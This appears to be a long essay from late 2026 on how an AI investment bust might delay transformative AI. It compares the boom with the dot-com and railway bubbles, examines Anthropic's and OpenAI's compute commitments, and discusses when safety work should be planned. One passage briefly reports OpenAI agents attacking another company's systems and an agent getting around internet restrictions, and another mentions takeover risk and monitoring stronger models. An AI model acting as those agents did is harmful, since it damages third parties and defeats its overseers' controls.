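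Doms also compared the boom with a Federal Reserve model of how much companies should invest in IT, given its cost. Falling prices explained most of the growth from 1994 to 1999, but the model predicted a 7.9% rise in 2001, when investment fell by 7.8% in the data then available. Most businesses had therefore responded sensibly to cheaper equipment, and the excess was concentrated in telecoms and dotcoms. In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, McCarthy agrees that communications companies' overly optimistic profit expectations probably drove an unsustainable surge in 2000.

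IT investment regained its previous level after the boom collapsed, but Doms (2005), in *IT investment*, found that it was growing more slowly than in the late 1990s. If AI investment followed the same pattern, the delay to transformative AI would keep getting longer even after spending returned to its 2026 level.

Internet use kept growing through the dot-com crash. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about 60% in 2003, according to the Pew Research Center, and US online retail sales roughly doubled over the same period. A company that earned its money from internet users could benefit from this growth if it could pay its bills until it made a profit.

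US investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked relative to GDP in December 2000, nine months after the Nasdaq did, according to a Jefferies report summarised by NDTV Profit. AI shares peaked in October 2026, so on the same timetable AI spending would not start falling until mid-2027. Strong capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter is therefore weak evidence that companies will avoid a contraction.

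### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Odlyzko calls the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history, measured by real investment relative to the size of the economy. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it took about 6 or 7% of national income. Spending lagged because investors had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which companies demanded as they built, so shareholders kept paying for railways they already knew were bad investments.

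The British railway companies had underestimated their costs and building times and expected revenue far too soon. Their shareholders lost heavily, but the lines stayed open because fares and freight charges covered running expenses, though not the cost of construction. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and about 6,000 in 1850. Odlyzko notes that many people partly credited the new network for the Victorian boom that followed.

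He also thinks that the crash did limited damage to the economy because shareholders bore the losses and major banks escaped them. That may understate the damage, since Britain had a banking panic in October 1847, which historians attribute partly to the railways' demand for money and partly to a bad harvest. Railroads in the United States relied more on debt and borrowed heavily by selling bonds. When buyers ran short, many railroads went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, according to EconoFact. The panic of 1873 and a long depression followed.

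### Carlota Perez's theory of installation and deployment

The best-known general theory of these episodes comes from Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including the age of steam and railways and the age of information technology. Each begins with an installation period of two or three decades, in which financiers pay for the new technology and eventually overpay, followed by a crash. If governments then adapt laws and institutions to the technology, a deployment period begins. Established businesses spread the technology through the economy, and many more people benefit.

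In Perez's account, bubbles are useful because they fund a complete network before any part of it can run at a profit. A railway between two towns is worth more once it connects to fifty others, but ordinary investors will not wait that long for a return.

Economic historians have long doubted that technology moves in regular waves. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984 that any theory of such waves must explain why innovations cluster, why they affect the whole economy, and why the pattern repeats at similar intervals, and that existing theories had not. Robert Fogel's work on American railroads casts doubt on the idea that one network can define an era. He estimated in 1964 that US output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railroads, because canals and wagons would have carried much of the freight.

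The years after 2000 also fit the theory poorly. US productivity growth slowed after about 2004, when deployment should have been raising it. Perez has since treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one long turning point. That may be right, but a theory whose turning point can shift by eight years is little help to someone deciding how many years of cash to hold. In *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found little evidence that investment booms raise economic growth in the following five years, even when new technology drives them. In their comparison, growth fell by more than one percentage point on average in the year after a boom ended, and fell most after the dotcom boom. Five years is too short to rule out the benefits Perez expects over decades.

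Perez does not think AI data centres are infrastructure in her sense. She told Transformer that railways and electricity gave businesses access to new markets, whereas data centres produce something for sale, like "very expensive steel plants", and deliver it over an internet that already exists. If she is right, a crash would leave behind spare production capacity, and AI companies would lose much of the long-term benefit that made earlier bubbles worth having.

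### How well does the comparison fit AI?

#### Size

In late 2026 commentators often repeated that AI investment will take 3.6% of US output, compared with 2.2% for the railroads. Both figures come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper. The 3.6% is the projected yearly average for 2025–2032 if developers complete 183 gigawatts of US data centres and start work on another 118 by 2032. The United States now has about 57 gigawatts (CNA, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). The railroad figure is an average for 1870–1890 (Prospect, *AI's railroad to corruption*). In October, a chart in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) labelled these numbers "peak investment", which overstates what AI companies have already spent and understates the railroads' best years.

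Rival estimates give quite different rankings. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who put the railroads far ahead of AI.

| Source | AI | Telecoms | US railroads | What the AI figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026 draft | 2.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | Projected average, 2025–2032 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 3.6% | Just over 1% | 2.2% | Projected average, 2025–2032 |
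| Kedrosky (Advisor Perspectives) | 1.2% | 1% | 6% | Spending in 2025 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 1% | not given | not given | Data centres and IT factories, mid-2025 |

Kedrosky's telecom figure is for the peak of the boom, and his railroad figure is probably also close to a peak. Aldasoro and colleagues thought the AI boom was about half as large as the rise in IT investment during the 1990s, but it has grown since then. The hyperscalers' US spending alone may reach 2% of GDP in 2026, and Jefferies puts all investment in software and information-processing equipment at 5.35% of GDP in September, compared with 4.46% at the 2000 peak. AI investment is therefore already larger than the telecom boom was, but it will pass the railroads only if companies carry out their plans. Parekh cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of the US data-centre pipeline is credible. If only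 that share of Van Nieuwerburgh's projected $10.3 trillion were spent, average spending would fall from 3.6% to about 1.3% of GDP.

#### Useful life

Fibre and railways could remain usable until demand grew. Most of the cost of a cable is digging the trench and installing the duct, which lasts for decades, and the fibre inside is fairly cheap to replace. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres may last only three to five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claims five to six years for its chips, servers and networking equipment, according to Realtid's *Bäst före 2029?*, though he has an obvious interest in a long estimate. Even on Jassy's figures, chips bought in 2026 would be near the end of their lives by the end of a five-year glut.

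An AI data center's building and power supply last longer than its IT equipment. A 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, which Van Nieuwerburgh divides into $5.6 billion for IT equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. The buildings and grid connections are AI's closest equivalent to telecom ducts. They would be valuable after a bust because getting a new grid connection can take years, but future chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can provide.

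Greenstein also doubts that anyone could find another use for remote data centres full of specialised chips. A reader of the article objected that distance matters little for most AI services, since a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. If training budgets collapsed, many of these sites could therefore still run existing models for customers. As with the railways, owners would keep them open only while revenue covered running costs. Electricity makes those costs much higher for a data centre than for a buried cable.

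#### Capacity in use

Customers appear to be using the new AI capacity, unlike the fibre that lay unused in 2002. Much of the planned overbuilding also hasn't happened yet. Parekh reports that the neocloud Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned. Its backers can still cancel most of the planned expansion, whereas telecom companies had already laid their excess fibre.

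Data centres are full today, but future ones may still be unprofitable. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, according to CNA, that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. Reaching that from OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $100 billion would require growth of roughly 80% a year. Telecom companies failed even though traffic doubled every year, because they had built for much faster growth. AI companies could likewise grow rapidly and still be unable to repay their lenders.

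#### Cash and debt

The largest AI spenders began with little debt, unlike many telecom companies of the 1990s. But in 2026, the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet is likely to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had more than $200 billion of loans to AI-related companies.

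Some of the new borrowing does not appear in the borrower's accounts. A joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion of debt for Hyperion, a data centre worth about $30 billion. Meta can end its lease every four years, but must then cover the shortfall if the data centre sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Lenders are therefore much safer than those who financed Global Crossing, as long as Meta stays financially healthy. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have weaker protection. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so in a slump it could lose its customers and still owe the rent.

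#### Growth in use

If investment fell, people would probably keep using AI, as they kept using the internet after the dot-com crash. That would help companies with paying customers but would do less to bring transformative AI closer. In 2003, the internet could change the economy using cables and computers that already existed or were getting cheaper every year, whereas transformative AI needs better models, which depend on continued investment.

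### Booms whose technology disappointed

People remember railways and the internet because they succeeded. The bicycle boom of the 1890s is a similar case. Will Quinn, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, told The Hustle that about three-quarters of the roughly 400 bicycle companies that had gone public in Birmingham were bankrupt about a year later, but the bicycle survived and helped prepare the way for the car industry. Looking only at such cases will always make it seem that investors were right about the technology and wrong only about the date.

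US utilities cancelled more than 100 planned nuclear reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and companies began building almost no new ones for the next three decades, although existing plants kept producing electricity. AI has also had "winters", when funding became scarce for years after systems failed to do what their makers had promised.

The cause of a collapse is a better guide to how long investment will take to recover than how far share prices fall. Before the 2000 crash, investors misjudged how fast demand would grow and how much companies could charge, but the internet worked and kept getting cheaper. If AI funding fell while models were improving and customers were paying for them, a reasonable first guess is that investment would recover in around three years, though the most indebted builders would take longer. If funding fell because models had stopped improving, nuclear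 power and the AI winters would be closer precedents, and investment might not recover for a decade or more.

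## How would AI companies adapt?

An AI company can best protect itself against a late arrival of transformative AI by ordering less compute than it hopes to need. Once it has signed contracts, most of its other options save little money or depend on someone else's help. In late 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to survive several years without growth, while OpenAI would have needed new capital or easier contract terms. Alphabet and Meta can wait longer than either because they can fund AI from their other businesses.

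### Betting on revenue two years ahead

AI companies order data centres one to two years before they can use them, so they have to guess what they will earn by the time the bills arrive. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he was not buying far more compute, given that he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion. At that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

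The table shows what would happen to a company that signed such a contract and then grew more slowly.

| Revenue growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| 9x a year | $90 billion | $810 billion | $190 billion |
| 5x a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| 10x a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

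Amodei said that no hedge on earth could save the company even if its revenue reached $800 billion.

He therefore buys less compute than his forecast would justify. If he thought tenfold and fivefold growth equally likely, his average forecast for the end of 2027 would be $625 billion, but buying that much compute would give Anthropic an even chance of bankruptcy. If he bought $250 billion's worth, Anthropic would survive in both cases but would have to turn customers away if growth were tenfold. Amodei accepts the risk of losing those customers. He told Patel that the sums a company could safely support were in the hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions.

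His main worry was slow adoption. He was fairly confident about the technology, but thought the trillions in revenue might come one or two years later, or at most five. Patel objected that this caution would suit someone who expected to wait ten years, and that a rival willing to spend a trillion would get more research done. Amodei answered that the rival might go bankrupt first and that extra research compute brings diminishing returns. Amodei's argument is stronger, because a company can be nearly sure of success and still be unable to afford a delay. For the same reason, outsiders cannot infer a chief executive's AI timeline from the size of his orders.

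Anthropic turned out to have bought too little compute. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Tenfold annual growth would have brought it to only about $68 billion by then. The company usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It could afford that mistake. In October the run rate rose by $10 billion, which would compound to growth of about 5x a year. That is the rate at which the company in Amodei's example goes bankrupt, though a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

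### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Press reports disagree about both companies' finances, often because they count different things. Reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion, $895 billion and $901 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces the $518 billion figure to a Reuters report on an earlier confidential prospectus and the $807 billion figure to a MarketWatch estimate. The other two come from successive versions of Anthropic's public filing. The latest version, from 10 November, lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150–175 billion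 of possible payments because those deals have no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

The reported size of Anthropic's November share sale also varies. Buyers paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares, including about 23 million that the company's founders sold for roughly $2 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a total of more than $107 billion because it includes a $26 billion private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

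OpenAI publishes less about its finances. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* cites two separate reports of the $50 billion run rate mentioned earlier, one from Reuters for September and one from the Wall Street Journal for November. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) cites The Information's estimate that OpenAI could burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast.

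| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $81 billion (31 October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Revenue booked, July–September | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Profit or cash flow | Operating loss of $0.6 billion, July–September | Up to $45 billion of cash burned in 2026 |
| Funds at end of September | About $132 billion in cash and short-term investments | More than $130 billion on its balance sheet |
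| Raised from share sales in November | About $105 billion for the company | None; a listing is possible in 2027 |
| Compute commitments to end of 2030 | About $452 billion | About $750 billion |

Anthropic's small loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting entry for the increased value of notes that holders could exchange for shares, whose price had risen. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts the company's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

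By a rough calculation, Anthropic could perhaps meet its compute contracts until the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) implies that about 19% of revenue goes on partner fees and marketing, which would leave about $66 billion a year for compute. The contracts average $106 billion a year, so Anthropic would fall about $170 billion short by the end of 2030. It had roughly $237 billion after the share sale, so about $67 billion would be left for staff, taxes and any spending outside the contracts, which would be tight. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around the start of 2030.

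OpenAI could not pass the same test without help. Even if it spent all of a flat $50 billion a year on compute, it would fall more than $500 billion short of its commitments by the end of 2030, and its present funds cover about a quarter of that shortfall. This estimate is less certain than the one for Anthropic, because OpenAI may already have paid part of the $750 billion it has committed and outsiders do not know how much it could cancel.

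OpenAI also has a harder time raising money. It filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled one out for 2026, and it has since cut the size and target valuation of its latest private funding round, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic sold its shares during the November sell-off and still got more than it had asked for. OpenAI may be selling its shares in 2027, after another year of spending and perhaps in a worse market.

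OpenAI's stalled revenue is weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive late. Puru Saxena, an analyst quoted by Clubic, thinks the company may be losing customers to rivals. Anthropic's growth in October supports his explanation.

### Ways to save money or earn more

#### Renegotiating or reselling compute

Reuters reported that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion in its earlier prospectus even if it didn't use the computing capacity. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company in this position can ask its suppliers for better terms or find someone else to use the chips.

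Broadcom, Anthropic's main equipment supplier, would have a reason to negotiate. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks finance a new company to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the shortfall up to that level. If Anthropic still owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion, so both might prefer to let Anthropic make smaller payments over a longer period.

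Another agreement with Broadcom would make a delay more expensive. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills with notes that carry 9% interest. If it does not meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

Rival AI companies already rent compute to each other. SpaceX's AI unit has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Capacity was scarce in the autumn of 2026, so a company that had ordered too much could probably have rented it out at a profit. In a general slump, many companies would try to rent out their excess at once.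 Anthropic would have particular trouble renting out the Google-designed chips that Broadcom makes for it, because fewer customers can use them than Nvidia's.

#### Moving compute and staff towards products

Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company's profits. The company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for serving customers and half for research. Customers pay $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion, the company loses $25 billion, and its researchers have $75 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. The researchers run short of compute later, when the company can no longer afford its next order.

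A company under pressure could do the opposite and move chips from research to serving paying customers. Anthropic has many chips it could move, since training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took at most 27%. Each dollar it spent on serving brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Moving chips raises revenue almost immediately while customers are waiting for capacity, but it would not help a company whose customers had left. Patel also suggests that a company that stopped training new models might enjoy its higher profits for only about two months before rivals overtook it.

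OpenAI is looking for revenue elsewhere by selling harder to businesses, preparing models for markets such as cybersecurity and showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertising had a run rate of about $3 billion in early December, or 6% of the company's total. OpenAI's overall run rate was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, a gap of about $12 billion. Advertising would have to grow fivefold to close that gap alone.

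#### Prices and staff

Price rises look difficult, because companies have been competing to make AI cheaper. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of the year, so it could cut prices further if a rival did. A company without that margin would have to choose between losing money and losing customers. Cutting free access would be easier but would save little. Free use accounted for at most $640 million, or about 7%, of Anthropic's compute bill in those six months.

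Job cuts would also help less than they did in 2001, when Amazon shed staff on its way to its first profit. Anthropic's adjusted costs were a little under $15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. Compute made up about $9 billion and partner fees and marketing about $3 billion, which left about $3 billion for staff and everything else. Cutting that last portion by a fifth would save just over $1 billion a year, while the company's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the next twelve months. The company would also lose people whose skills take years to replace.

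#### Finding a rich owner

A company that runs out of options can sell itself to a richer one. Elon Musk's AI business is already a unit of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in a share sale in June (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Alphabet supports Google DeepMind and, as of February, planned up to $185 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). For such owners, a two-year delay would mean a poor return on one of several businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to support them in the meantime.

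Rich parent companies also face limits on AI spending, as the cash deficits at Alphabet and Meta suggest. Their shareholders may accept two years of losses but not six. However, a parent company can cut its AI budget gradually, while an independent company may be unable to raise any money from investors.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own its shares or finance its equipment, so its backing is something between that of a parent company and that of ordinary investors. That helps as long as the suppliers are doing well. In a slump, their sales and the value of their Anthropic holdings would fall together, so they might withdraw their support just when Anthropic needed it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose estimates of AI investment appeared earlier, told Fortune that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

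### Slowing down by choice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed a voluntary slowdown, in which companies would cause the delay themselves. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make them safer. Seven months earlier, in February, he had warned that an error of one year could bankrupt a company.

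Those two positions are compatible if revenue can keep growing while progress slows. Anthropic's existing models still have many potential customers, and the company bought less compute than it would need in its best-case forecast. A company that had ordered enough for the fastest possible progress could not afford to support a slowdown.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays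 next AI model for safety work*, but Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models. It will extend the training delay if its safeguards are not ready by January.

Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

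Slowing down could make Anthropic more profitable, but only if it uses the idle chips to serve paying customers. Világgazdaság argues that profits could rise because 73% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of the year went on things other than serving those customers. But Anthropic has already contracted for the compute, and its commitments for the next year come to nearly $1.4 billion a week, or about $8 billion over six weeks, whether or not it trains a new model. For most of 2026 it has had customers willing to pay for that compute, but the models it has postponed would have brought in revenue too.

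The six-week delay did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their sale price soon after listing but stood 45% above it on 3 December, three days after the announcement. Many other things moved share prices that week, so we can't conclude more than that from the price.

A company that pauses by choice keeps its chips, cash and researchers, can put them to work on safety, and can resume when it wants to. If lenders instead refuse to fund its next data centre, the company loses that compute, and its managers spend the extra time looking for money. Lenders also stop the weakest borrower first, whether or not its model is the most dangerous. But a lack of money can hold back several companies at once for years, whereas a company that pauses alone falls behind. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes most of its support for pacing conditional on the rest of the industry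 doing the same. He also takes it to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

That conflicts with Anthropic's own policy proposals. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) wants laws to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. A legal limit would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company could accept it without falling behind them, but its lenders would still expect to be paid on schedule. If the limit slowed development for several years, lenders would therefore have to agree to new payment terms, or the law would have to let companies keep earning money from their existing models.

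### Safety work when money is short

Financial pressure could weaken safety work. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race among a few companies for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. A safety team costs money and rarely brings in measurable revenue. Many of the people Anthropic has moved to safety projects used to train models or run them for customers, so the company would be tempted to move them back if it were short of revenue. It might also shorten its tests to release a product sooner. Its notes to Broadcom would add to the temptation, because its interest bill would rise if a delay caused it to miss the revenue conditions.

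Ordinary shareholders may have less influence at Anthropic than at most companies. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the founders will largely control the company as long as enough of them stay. The founders could tolerate a low share price, but they could not ignore a supplier or bank that stopped giving the company credit.

The opposite argument is that a shortage of money slows the race. Companies with less capital train smaller models, and a company loses less by waiting if its rivals are also short of money. It may even prefer to earn what it can from its current models. Outside researchers would then have more time to find problems in those models before anyone replaced them with stronger ones.

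Companies with rich owners are the main difficulty for this argument. If a slump stopped OpenAI and Anthropic but Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX kept building, the race would continue with fewer competitors, and Anthropic would have less influence over it. Amodei believes that good safety practices spread because job candidates and customers reward the companies that adopt them, and that this works best when the most careful company is also the leader. A slump would probably weaken that effect, since candidates with fewer job offers can demand less from employers.

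Anthropic's past conduct does not settle how it would behave when short of money. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. The latest postponement came less than two weeks after Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion, when it could easily afford a six-week delay. OpenAI is closer to a real test because its revenue is flat and its funding round was smaller than it had wanted. If it kept its safety staff and held back an unsafe model that customers were waiting to buy, that would be much better evidence that such commitments can survive a long wait for transformative AI.

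## Which arrival dates should people plan for?

People should plan for the dates at which their own work would do the most good, after allowing for how likely each date is. For a researcher who can already do useful safety work, that probably means the next few years. A funder, or someone building an institution, has good reason to plan for the mid-2030s or beyond. The estimates behind this advice are rough, and modest changes to them can reverse which dates take priority.

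### Probability and leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the probability of an arrival date from its leverage. Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if transformative AI arrived at that date, leaving aside how likely the date is. To value a project, a planner multiplies the two for each date and adds up the results:

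expected value = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × leverage at that date)

Suppose a donor can pay for a security audit that takes a few months or a training programme that takes six years. The audit does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives within three years and 2 units if it arrives later, when companies will have replaced the systems it checked. The programme does nothing if AI arrives early and 12 units of good if it arrives late. The donor should choose the audit if early arrival is more likely than not, and the programme otherwise. But if the programme did 42 units of good after a late arrival instead of 12, it would be the better choice unless the chance of early arrival was above 80%.

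People who lengthen their timelines update the probabilities but often forget to check the leverage. If the programme does 12 units of good, a donor whose estimate of early arrival falls from 70% to 40% should switch to it. If it does 42 units, the donor should have chosen it even at 70%, so the new forecast doesn't change the choice.

Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. In Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from before November 2026, the most likely US presidential term had a 35% chance of including the arrival date, so a plan that worked only in that term would probably have failed.

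### Reasons to plan for an early date

If transformative AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to prepare for it, so each person's work matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified this effect in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* by comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He assumed nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work on it. Going from 100 researchers to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher helps ten times as much in the smaller field.

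His model multiplies three ratios. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the medians were:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
- The late-AI problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

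Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI was much less likely. The result depends heavily on the last ratio, and guesses for that ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, work on late AI would be about twice as valuable. "Early" meant any date up to 2035, which includes most of the dates people argue about in 2026.

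The ratio of 1.5 is based on predictability. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, today's companies will probably build it with today's methods, and researchers can already run experiments on similar systems. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord called the difficulty of planning far ahead "nearsightedness". Specific research done decades early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or use a method that newer tools have made obsolete.

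AI takeover is probably also more likely if transformative AI arrives early. Forethought expects progress to speed up more sharply after an early arrival, which would leave people less time to use weaker, trusted models to monitor and restrain stronger ones. But early arrival could also lower the risk, because current models learn from human writing and may be easier to align than whatever replaces them.

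But high risk doesn't always mean high leverage. In a common model (the logistic curve), a little extra effort helps in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that things go well without it, so effort matters most when success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. Extra effort then does 4.4 times as much good at the early date (0.21 against 0.0475). For a pessimist who puts those chances at 10% and 50%, it does 2.8 times as much good at the late date. Two people can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which date to plan for, because one thinks the early case is nearly hopeless.

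### Reasons to plan for a late date

Money, skills and the number of people working on a problem can all grow over a longer wait. Forethought gives past annual growth of 10–25% for the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good and have funded much AI safety work. Nine more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. That is a reason to start work that adds to this growth, but a much weaker reason to do research now for the 2030s, because each contribution will matter less in a field several times larger.

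Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work and that the field grows exponentially, so anyone who makes the field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. If success depends on the logarithm of total effort, that extra 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, and the neglect of early AI matters much less. The median guess was that late arrival was 4.5 times as likely as early arrival, but that the late-AI problem had already received three times as much work, so the same effort would be a third as large a percentage increase. Work on late AI therefore came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between his two models. Writing a technical paper is closer to the model that favours early dates, while recruiting and training researchers is closer to the one that favours late dates.

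Understanding improves as well. People have analysed AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years, so another decade may reveal dangers and opportunities that nobody is working on yet. Individuals also gain seniority, so a junior official who has no influence in 2027 may run a department in 2035, and someone who wins a state election can use that office to reach a more powerful one.

Some work also has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, and hiring more people does not speed it up much. In 2014 Ord was less certain of this argument for starting early than of the others. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, which would justify starting somewhat early but not a decade early. Treaties and academic fields probably take longer, since governments and universities have to agree at each stage.

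Apart from neglect, the main argument against planning for late dates is that safety researchers may lose influence. Many safety researchers work at or with the leading AI companies, so those companies may adopt their ideas. If a government project or a Chinese company takes the lead by 2040, these researchers may have no access to the decision-makers.

### Can slow projects wait until the early dates have passed?

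Supporters of planning for early dates appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open. They argue that work for an early arrival must happen now or never, while work for a late arrival can wait until the early dates have passed. People who spend 2026 on slow projects will have wasted the year if AI comes in 2027, but those who spend it on urgent projects will still have 19 years to do the rest if AI comes in 2045.

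This works well for projects that someone can start later and finish at the same speed. It fails for an eight-year project if transformative AI arrives in January 2035, because the project has to start by January 2027, before anyone can see how that year turns out. Waiting does less harm if AI arrives later, but it still does some. A movement that grows 10–25% a year and starts two years late is 17–36% smaller at every later date than if it had started on time, until it stops growing. The gap eventually closes if the movement reaches the same maximum size whenever it starts.

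People can also end up waiting indefinitely. If transformative AI had not arrived by January 2029, the median arrival date under Kokotajlo's earlier distribution would still be about four years away. A person who postpones slow projects whenever the median is four years away would postpone them again then. To use option value sensibly, people need to set a date in advance, such as the end of 2027, when some of them will switch to slower work even if early arrival still looks likely.

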